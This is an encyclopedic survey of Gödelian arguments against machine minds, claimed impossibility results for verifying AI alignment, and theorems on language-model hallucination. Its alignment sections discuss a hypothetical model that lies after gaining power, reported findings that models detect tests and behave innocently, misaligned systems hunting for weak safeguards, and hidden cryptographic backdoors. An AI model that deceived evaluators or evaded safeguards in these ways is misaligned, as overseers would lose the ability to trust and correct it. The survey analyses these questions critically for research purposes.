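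McCarthy also thought that Penrose allowed himself kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denied to machines, including reasoning about theories in general and drawing provisional conclusions that new information may overturn. McCarthy believed mathematicians used this second kind of reasoning when they came to accept the axiom of choice, a once-controversial principle of set theory.

Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, replied with a satire set in a distant future, where grateful robots keep Penrose alive while he prepares a 25,000-page rebuttal of his critics. They celebrate his birthday because, when such a distinguished defender of human superiority failed, the public concluded that the position was wrong. According to Moravec's robot, researchers had meanwhile "simply kept evolving their systems on exponentially growing computer power".

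### The journal issue of 2020

In 2020 the Polish journal *Studia Semiotyczne* returned to the question. Krajewski wrote in the issue that one of his main reasons for refuting the argument again was that people still supported it. Computers now show some intelligent behaviour, so he also raised the newer question of whether Gödel's results limit people's ability to build intelligent machines. Following Gödel, he thought they do.

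The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker was blunter, calling the argument "a thoroughly dead horse" in *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (2020) before criticizing it again. Raatikainen's criticisms of Lucas and Penrose appeared in the same issue. The discussion had reopened, but these three contributors reached the same conclusion as Putnam.

### Why the argument kept a public following

It is easy to state the argument and leave out the condition that the person must first know the machine is consistent. Krajewski notes that popular books, such as Rebecca Goldstein's 2005 book on Gödel, have kept repeating the argument.

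Many people also want the conclusion to be true. Krajewski says the argument has a "mystical" charm, and that some of its supporters hope to confirm with mathematical rigour that the soul and free will exist. According to him, Lucas makes this motive explicit in his 1970 book, *The Freedom of the Will*. Readers with such hopes have little reason to look for the missing condition.

Penrose's reputation also helped. *The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995), an interview published the same year as the *Psyche* symposium, covered why he thought people would always be cleverer than computers, a much broader claim than any theorem about Gödel sentences. His 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics was for work on black holes, which has nothing to do with minds, but it brought him a new audience. *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020), an interview for *The Spectator* in the month of the prize, included his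 views on AI hype.

Penrose has kept that audience. *Roger Penrose and Me* (Kuhn, 2025) introduced a six-part interview for the programme *Closer To Truth*. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026, Penrose discusses why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

Other writers have applied the same theorems to current AI. Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, presents Gödel's proof as relevant to a boom that largely assumes intelligence is a matter of scale. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) is more cautious. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, he concedes that Turing's unsolvable problems do not settle whether machines can be conscious, but thinks they should make people wary of assuming that digital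 computers can reproduce whatever a brain does. Turing's result gives little support even to this weaker claim, because it would separate brains from computers only if brains could solve the problems that computers can't, and nobody has shown that they can.

### Effects on research

Neither McCarthy nor Moravec mentions a grant lost or a project dropped because of Penrose. McCarthy wrote that AI was making "definite progress on difficult scientific problems" and did not need new physics. Both men had an interest in playing down a critic's influence, and neither could know how many students had chosen another subject after reading *The Emperor's New Mind*. But the known setbacks in AI funding have other explanations. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill badly damaged AI in Britain. Lighthill pointed to disappointing results and to how quickly the number of possibilities grows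 as problems get larger. The American cuts of the late 1980s began before Penrose's first book on the subject.

The Gödelian arguments also gave funding agencies little reason to change what they funded. Minsky and Papert had identified particular tasks that particular machines could not do, and agencies could fund a rival approach instead. Lucas and Penrose did not name any useful task at which a computer would fail, so a mechanist and an anti-mechanist could agree about what any planned program could do.

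The arguments had more visible effects elsewhere. According to Simply Charly, Hofstadter said Lucas's paper was one of the driving forces behind the ideas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, although he rejected its conclusion. In logic, the dispute led Reinhardt, Koellner and others to work out exactly what follows from various assumptions about truth and provability.

Penrose's search for non-computable physics also led to the theory of consciousness he developed with Hameroff, and to efforts to test it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too soon to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions. In 2020 physicists using a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported no sign of the faint radiation predicted by the simplest theory of gravitational collapse.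 The result rules out that theory but leaves others open.

Rucker points out that the quantum theory of the brain and the Gödelian argument are separate issues. An ordinary quantum computer cannot compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute with enough time, so mechanism could still be true even if experiments showed that the brain is a quantum computer.

### AI mathematics as evidence

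On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with the function *y* = *x*³, which is smooth but whose continuous inverse has no finite slope at zero. A single space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly refutes the conjecture. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the proof that such a space exists.

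This was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

No number of such results can refute the logical claim that Lucas and Penrose made. They were comparing machines with an idealised mind, and any consistent machine that proves theorems in arithmetic has a Gödel sentence it will never prove, whatever else it proves. If machines had failed to produce these results, that would not have confirmed the claim either. Lean's rules and standard axioms form a formal system, so a program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually have reached the one about the sphere. Gödel's theorem therefore gave no reason to think a machine could not find that proof.

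Lucas's argument requires a mind that can recognise every consistent system. Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, since such a mind must know whether Peano arithmetic remains consistent when the hypothesis is added as an axiom. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis. People now know, with a machine's help, that this system is consistent, which is far from the practical situation Lucas imagined.

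Penrose held that mathematicians find proofs through understanding and that understanding is not computable. If he were right, we would expect computers to do badly at problems that need new ideas. They could not make up for a lack of understanding by listing all possible proofs, because even an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^2000 strings of 1,000 symbols. A program that finds long proofs must therefore have some effective way of choosing what to try.

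Someone defending Penrose might reply that the machines relied on enormous amounts of computing. This is partly true of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved it in September with 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released in October took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Only 78 of those results were counterexamples, which a lucky search might find.

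Another possible reply is that the machines only recombine human ideas. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison reports having helped develop the programme behind one of OpenAI's two routes to the exotic sphere. But human mathematicians also build on each other's work, and finding where an old idea applies can be the hard part. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

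Some critics accept the results but deny that they amount to understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have not been. Their complaint is about what human readers gain, and it does not show that the machine lacked an ability it needed to find the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also wants to keep human understanding central to mathematics, but he credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use once they understood them.

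If these systems find proofs without being conscious of what the proofs mean, as Penrose could still say, then finding proofs does not require consciousness, and success in mathematics is no longer evidence that human brains use non-computable physics.

The results count against his practical expectation, though others also expected little of machines. When AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, few mathematicians had expected them to become so good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Many had dismissed the models because they made too many mistakes, not because of Gödel's theorem.

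## The claim that alignment cannot be verified or guaranteed

Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can do something machines cannot. More recently, researchers have used related theorems, and some from other fields, to argue that people cannot be sure what their machines will do. An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend. Some researchers claim that nobody can prove that an advanced system is aligned, while others claim that an aligned system is impossible. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a system could be aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

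### A program that misbehaves exactly if another program halts

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that nobody could reliably stop a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, from doing harm. Its proof is essentially that of Rice's theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, illustrates the proof with a two-line program that first runs some other program B and then does something harmful.

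Suppose a two-line program runs another program, B, and then does something harmful. If B only does arithmetic and is harmless in itself, the two-line program does harm exactly when B halts. A safety checker that was always right could therefore be used to determine whether any such B halts, which no program can do in every case.

For example, B might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. The checker would show the conjecture to be true by approving the two-line program, or false by rejecting it. A perfect safety checker would therefore also have to settle infinitely many mathematical questions, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

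The theorem is about procedures that must answer correctly for every program. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must assume that such a system might run any program as part of its operation. CSER replied that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

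The premise is more realistic now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own programs. But an agent's operators can stop any program that has not finished within an hour, and whether B halts within an hour is decidable. They can also deny the agent the means to carry out the harmful second line, so that it no longer matters whether B halts. Enforcing such limits on a very capable agent may be hard, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is impossible.

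According to CSER, many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were right, research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, would be largely pointless. CSER still regarded the unintended consequences of complex programs as a major source of risk, but for practical reasons rather than because of a theorem.

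### Guarantees built in from the start

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proved much the same theorem but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They assume a computable function, the judge, that determines whether a system's output is acceptable for a given input. Suppose a verifier could determine, for every system, whether all its outputs are acceptable. Somebody could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, gives an unacceptable output if the verifier passes it, and gives only acceptable outputs otherwise. The verifier would be wrong about this system either way.

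Melo and colleagues emphasize that the theorem is about arbitrary systems. Designers can start with a few components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them are guaranteed to be aligned.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always halts. If its input has *L* bits, one could run it on all 2^*L* possible inputs and submit every output to the judge. Its alignment is therefore decidable in principle, but this test is impractical because even a prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has nearly 10^241 possibilities.

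Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge examines each output before release, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a standard acceptable one, so the system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside it does. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they warn that the guarantee can fail for agents, which call a network repeatedly, because the loop may never end and the judge has examined only single outputs. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps solves the first problem.

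The second, harder problem is that harmless outputs can become harmful when combined. Two programs that halt will still halt when one runs after the other, but two harmless answers can be dangerous together if each describes half of a weapon. The method also depends on a judge that captures human values in computable form, which nobody has. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main practical difficulty. They also point out in the earlier version that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Their result supports building guarantees into a system's design, but most of the alignment problem remains in writing the judge.

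The two titles could mislead someone who reads no further, since one suggests an impossibility and the other a solution. The Wikipedia article *Outer alignment* reports both halves of the argument, which is better than the press did with the 2021 paper. But the article makes the solution sound closer than it is by listing constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic developed to block dangerous requests and answers, as examples of provably aligned designs. These classifiers are themselves trained neural networks, and they come with no proof that they catch everything.

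In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues can guarantee only a fixed system, whereas a truly general AI would modify itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether its next version will still be safe. He concludes that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system that has stopped changing in any meaningful way.

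This is Rice's theorem applied to modifications, and a similar reply is available. Designers could build a system that adopts a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. It would miss some safe improvements because it could not prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but his theorem does not show how much capability would be lost.

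He also argues that a second general AI could not supervise the first, because the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. But the checker in this design need not be a general AI. Checking a formal proof is far simpler than finding one, so mathematicians can rely on Lean to check proofs it could not have found.

### The claim from Gödel and Turing

In April 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues claimed in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* to have proved that perfect alignment of AI agents is mathematically unattainable. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the claim, and a King's College London press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), also called perfect alignment "mathematically impossible". The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment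 Problem* (2025), contains one argument from Gödel's theorem and another from the halting problem.

The argument from Gödel starts with the premise that a general AI must be able to carry out any computation, and so must work within an incomplete formal system. It will eventually meet a true statement that it cannot prove, and will then have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which may lead to unpredictable behaviour. Any constraints that people impose form a larger system, which is also incomplete.

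The argument is weakest where it infers unsafe behaviour from an unprovable statement. A crane might be programmed to move a load only when it can prove that nobody is underneath. If the program's formal system is incomplete, the crane may stand still when it could safely have moved. But if the system is sound and its information about the site is correct, the crane will never drop a load on anyone. To show that incompleteness makes an AI unsafe, the argument needs the further premise that the AI must act even when it has no proof that acting is safe.

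The halting argument uses an agent that simulates a program and whose answers settle down if and only if that program halts. No general method can tell whether such agents will settle down. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend this conclusion to "any LLM AI agent" (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of system behind current chatbots). But the proof concerns a family of specially constructed agents, and the question may be easy to answer for any particular one. Settling down is also different from alignment, because an agent could settle on harmful answers or keep varying harmless ones.

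Some people argue that if nobody can predict an AI system, nobody can steer it. This does not follow. Suppose a machine runs an unknown program for a million steps and then prints "no" regardless of the result. We know what the machine will print even if we can't predict what the program will do.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend a diverse population of competing AI systems that keep one another in check. They tested the idea in ten chatbot debates on ethical questions, which produced 1,029 comments. A human tried to provoke the proprietary models, and two of the open models were told to argue subversively. The open models changed their opinions more often and produced a wider range of views. These results are about how easily chatbots influence one another, so they are not evidence about whether alignment is possible.

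The case for diversity rests partly on a calculation that the chance of every agent being harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one is harmful is 65%, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. The calculation also assumes that the agents are independent, which is unlikely for systems trained on similar data. And if undecidability ruled out guarantees about a single agent, it would also rule out guarantees about a population.

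### Agarwal's three requirements

Undecidability in the strict sense does not apply to today's language models, which have a limited input length and finite numerical precision. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, recognises this and adds theorems that do not need unlimited memory. She considers a procedure that examines AI systems and certifies some of them as aligned, and asks whether it can meet three requirements:

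- It is sound, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, meaning that it certifies every aligned system.
- It is tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. Her first theorem is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For ordinary neural networks, the theorem relies on an earlier result that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so probably no fast method handles every network. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem.

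Her second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. She illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those values, so tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot tell them apart. A sound procedure with only these results cannot certify either one.

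But a single test at 0.05 tells them apart, because the first classifier outputs 1 there and the second outputs 0. A verifier that can read the value of θ needs no tests. The example works only for someone who does not know where to test and cannot inspect the classifier. People testing a large language model often face the same limits, but that is a linking premise, and the second theorem depends on it.

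Agarwal's own experiment uses interval bound propagation, which examines a system's internal computations to calculate the range of outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, if *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, then 2*x* + 1 lies between 2 and 3, and this one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The method is sound, but the range it calculates can be too wide. For *x* between 0 and 1, it gives *x* − *x* a range of −1 to 1 instead of exactly 0, because it treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated.

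Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. She takes this as confirmation that completeness fails. However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in part of the region, in which case the method was right not to certify it. An exact check would also be easy for a network this small. Its 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so checking the corners of the pieces is enough.

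Agarwal stresses that any two of the requirements are achievable together, and treats the choice between them as a guide for research.

| Requirement given up | What remains achievable | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact verification of moderately large networks on a bounded range of inputs | Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou |
| Completeness | A proof that covers a limited region of inputs | Bound propagation |
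| Soundness | Statistical evidence, with some chance of certifying a misaligned system | Benchmarks and adversarial testing |

Testing can provide strong but limited statistical evidence. If a system passes 30,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, provided that the tests resemble the cases it will encounter in use. Agarwal wants developers to specify what each safety claim covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content was accurate for the company's own test set but did not establish what the model might do outside it.

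Giving up completeness may be less of a loss than it seems, because a developer does not need to certify every aligned system. It would be enough to have a procedure that certifies one system good enough to use and never certifies a misaligned one. Agarwal's theorems do not rule out such a procedure, but they do not show that one is feasible either, because a procedure that rejects every system is also sound and tractable.

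### Software verification as a precedent

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but programmers have used formal verification for decades by restricting the programs they write and allowing the checker to answer "unknown". In 2003, a tool called Astrée proved automatically that the flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no errors such as division by zero. Astrée accepts only a restricted style of programming. When it cannot rule out an error, it raises an alarm, and a programmer investigates or rewrites the code.

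Verification can also cover much more than the absence of crashes. CSER mentions the proof that an operating system is correctly implemented. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, researchers in Australia completed a proof that it meets its specification. They had designed the kernel and its proof together.

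This is a convincing reply to anyone who concludes from Rice's theorem alone that verifying AI is hopeless, but it gives much less reason to expect that anyone will verify a large language model. Training selects a model's weights for performance, not for being easy to check, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. The seL4 proof also compares the code with a precise specification, and nobody has one for being helpful without doing harm.

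The precedent is more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls which files and networks it can reach. Engineers can write that code in a restricted style and specify what it must do. AI systems that can write machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce the effort this takes. Melo and colleagues endorse a more ambitious proposal, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to build advanced AI entirely from components with proven safety properties. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, but nobody has yet used this approach to build a system as capable as current language models.

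### Telling the truth until a certain date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the limits of evidence rather than of computation. His opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), compares two rules that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth, and the second is to do so only until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence available before that date fits both rules equally well. Arvan concludes that no safety test can establish which rule the model has learned, and that alignment research is "a fool's errand". Live Science republished the piece under a headline that began *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it* and went on to call control of such a system "a fallacy".

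Here the task is to work out from observations which rule a large language model has learned, and the standard is to exclude every alternative. No science meets that standard. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past observations never logically guarantee future ones. In the twentieth, Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". By the same reasoning, no test can show that a bridge will not collapse next January, but engineers still have good reasons to trust some bridges more than others.

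The problem also applies to Arvan's own solution. He thinks AI systems can be adequately aligned only as people are, through "police, military and social practices" that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But any evidence that deterrence works fits equally well with the rule that it works until a certain date and then stops.

Arvan adds that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results, but he accepts that infinitely many aligned goals fit them too. One example is telling the truth forever but using more commas after a certain date. Counting goals therefore does not show that misalignment is more likely. To show that, we would need a reason to think that training favours misaligned goals over aligned ones.

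There is such a reason to worry about AI in particular, because a language model, unlike a bridge under inspection, may recognise that it is being tested. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, cites a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that models sometimes detect a test and behave innocently to pass it. A model that behaves well only while watched is therefore more plausible than a grue emerald. But the support for this comes from experiments, and the logical argument adds little.

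Inspecting a model's internals could help, because the same weights cannot implement both rules. Apart from any deliberate randomness, a model's weights and input determine its output. A model that switches to lying on a certain date or on gaining power must contain something that detects the date or the power, and a model that always tells the truth does not need to connect such a detector to lying. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues more generally that people need to know how a system is organised as a whole to anticipate how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

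Researchers can change a model's internal state, as well as inspect it, and observe the effect on its behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024) examine the evidence from such causal interventions in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. If researchers found where a model represents the date, they could set that representation to next year and see whether the model starts to lie, much as one might test an alarm clock by moving its hands forward.

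Arvan dismisses interpretability research because it also examines the model in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. He is right that it does not give certainty, and current methods explain only parts of what large models do. Researchers might also have missed the place where the model represents the date. But then the obstacle is that people do not understand the weights well enough. Further research might improve that understanding, and the argument about dates gives no reason to think it cannot.

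### Safe systems of measure zero

A fourth argument is that safe systems are too rare to find. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) treats each setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and claims to prove that the safe settings have measure zero in this space. For example, a line drawn on a square has measure zero because it has no area. A point chosen at random in the square has zero probability of landing on it. Yao also claims that a typical training path never reaches the safe settings.

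The theorem covers a common type of neural network and counts a network as safe only if no input ever leads to a catastrophic output. A very small network refutes the theorem. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs *wx* + *b*, or zero if that is negative, and an output above 1 is catastrophic. The largest output occurs at one end of the range, so the network is safe whenever *b* and *w* + *b* are both at most 1. These settings fill a large area of the plane of possible *w* and *b* values. With *w* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the output never exceeds 0.5, and *w* and *b* can each change by 0.2 without making the network unsafe.

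Yao wrongly claims that some tiny change always makes a safe network unsafe, which is true only of a network on the very edge of safety. Yao also infers that a set has measure zero because it contains no solid region, but the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no complete interval and have measure 1. The conclusion would hold if safety required some output to equal an exact value, since *b* = 0.5 is only a line in the plane and so has measure zero, but safety rarely requires that.

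Yao's own simulation also counts against the theorem. He generated 50,000 simple random policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met his safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, he should have found none.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would have little bearing on training, because training does not choose weights at random. When we fit a straight line to data, the best slope and intercept form a single point in the plane of possible pairs. That point has measure zero, and a typical path through the plane misses it. Gradient descent still gets arbitrarily close to it, because each step reduces the error. Yao calculates that finding a safe network with a million weights by sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. Sampling would also be a hopeless way to find a network that writes grammatical English, but training routinely finds such networks.

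The important question is therefore whether training pushes a network towards safe behaviour. Yao argues that it pushes the network away, because becoming more capable means learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions to them. This may be true of some kinds of training, but it is an empirical claim, and he supports it only with a sketch. He also argues that learning from experience to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million examples. That is roughly right for examples collected at random, but trainers can create rare situations deliberately, as flight instructors do with simulators.

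Two of Yao's other results are better supported. He proves, much as Agarwal does, that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is intractable in the worst case. He argues that the worst case matters because a capable misaligned system would search for situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a given network, but the theorem is about the worst network for a given checker, and developers can try to avoid building networks that are hard to check.

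He also describes a system whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. This limits what inspection can achieve when somebody has hidden the behaviour deliberately, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary training to produce something similar.

### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the broadest position. According to Gumbau Mezquita, he introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. He argues partly that any verifier, whether a person or a program, may be faulty and so needs another verifier, which means that more checking can increase confidence but never produce certainty. Melo and colleagues also cite a survey of impossibility results about AI that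 he wrote with Mario Brcic.

This reasoning applies to everything people check, including bridges, medicines and mathematical proofs, so it cannot by itself show that AI is especially unsafe. Yampolskiy demands more of advanced AI because a single failure might be irreversible. Yao makes a similar point by calculating that a system that takes 1,000 decisions per second and makes a catastrophic error once in a billion decisions will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. The calculation leaves out safeguards that might catch an error before it does damage, but it illustrates why a failure rate acceptable elsewhere might not be acceptable for advanced AI.

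Yampolskiy concludes that people who want to build superintelligence should first have to show that they can control it. This demand is reasonable because the stakes are high and no one can currently prove much about large models. The lack of a demonstrated method of control is enough to justify it, even without an impossibility theorem. But the demand has to accept evidence short of certainty, because otherwise no developer could meet it, however safe the system.

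## The claim that language models cannot be made truthful or honest

Yampolskiy's argument covers everything an AI system might do. A narrower group of theorems concerns whether language models state falsehoods. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact, though some of the theorems define the word more broadly. Many readers have taken these results to show that models will always hallucinate, and some have gone on to doubt that anyone could build an honest one.

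### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A model is accurate if what it asserts is true. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It is honest if it asserts only what it believes.

A speaker can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A doctor in 1750 who prescribed bleeding for a fever was usually honest but wrong. A liar with false beliefs may tell the truth by accident. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not very useful. Most of the theorems concern accuracy, and some of these assume calibration, so a conclusion about honesty needs a further premise.

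### A truth that every model gets wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They count any program that always halts with an output as a language model. They say a model hallucinates on a truth function if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. They prove that for any list of models that a program could generate, there is a computable truth function on which every model in the list hallucinates.

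The proof is the diagonal argument, familiar from the halting problem. The table shows how four invented models answer four questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **I don't know** | no | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 4 | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | yes | no |

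The correct answers differ from the bold ones, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Each stage of a model's training has its own row, so more training does not help. A small change produces infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question *n* differs from the answers of all the first *n* models, model 5 is wrong on question 5 and on every later question. (The questions then need more than two possible answers.)

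Xu and colleagues point out that one such list includes every existing language model. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one.

This overlooks that the correct answers in the proof are defined to contradict the models' answers. In the table, the correct answer to question 1 is "no" only because model 1 answered "yes", whereas the capital of France does not depend on any model's answer. The theorem rules out a model that could learn every computable function from examples, but people want a model that is right about one particular world.

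Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are too hard for particular kinds of model, and these limits are real. One is to print every string of *n* characters that can be made from two letters. For *n* = 100 there are about 10^30 such strings, so no computer could finish. But a reply that the list is too long to print would be true, even though their definition counts it as a hallucination.

### Whether "I don't know" is an error

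Under the formal definition, any output other than the correct one is a hallucination, including "I don't know", as with model 2. Later in the paper, however, Xu and colleagues allow a model to decline any number of questions and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim only that a model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world".

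A pocket calculator correctly answers sums it has never been given before, and it would be wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for calculations and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is correct, this system never states a falsehood.

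Because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can answer every question without error. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers, and claims no new theorem about computation. Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or search engine. Many chatbots now have such sources.

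### How rare the errors can be

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version of the diagonal theorem. They also prove that the errors can be made arbitrarily rare. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the chance of being asked one of them is less than one in a million.

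The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty answer to any other question. If the training answers are correct and future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, enough examples will cover nearly everything people ask. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, with only 1% of questions longer than 20 characters, the formula requires nearly 10^34 examples.

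Suzuki and colleagues use this program to show that if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They do not recommend the program itself. The example also shows that the definition of a false statement matters. The memorising program's only errors are empty answers, so if silence does not count as a false statement, it never states a falsehood.

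The guarantee covers questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and it provides little assurance about questions that someone has chosen. Suppose a model is wrong on one question in a million. An ordinary user may never notice, but an attacker who tries ten million random questions should find about ten errors and can then exploit one of them repeatedly. Someone who knows where the model is weak would need fewer attempts.

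Rare errors also matter when a system makes very many decisions, as in Yao's calculation, or when each step depends on the previous ones. An agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake.

### Facts that appear only once

Statistical results explain more of the errors that people encounter. Developers first train a base model to predict the text in a large collection (pretraining), then train it further to turn it into an assistant (post-training). Kalai and Vempala proved that even if the collection contains no errors, a calibrated base model must state falsehoods at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts.

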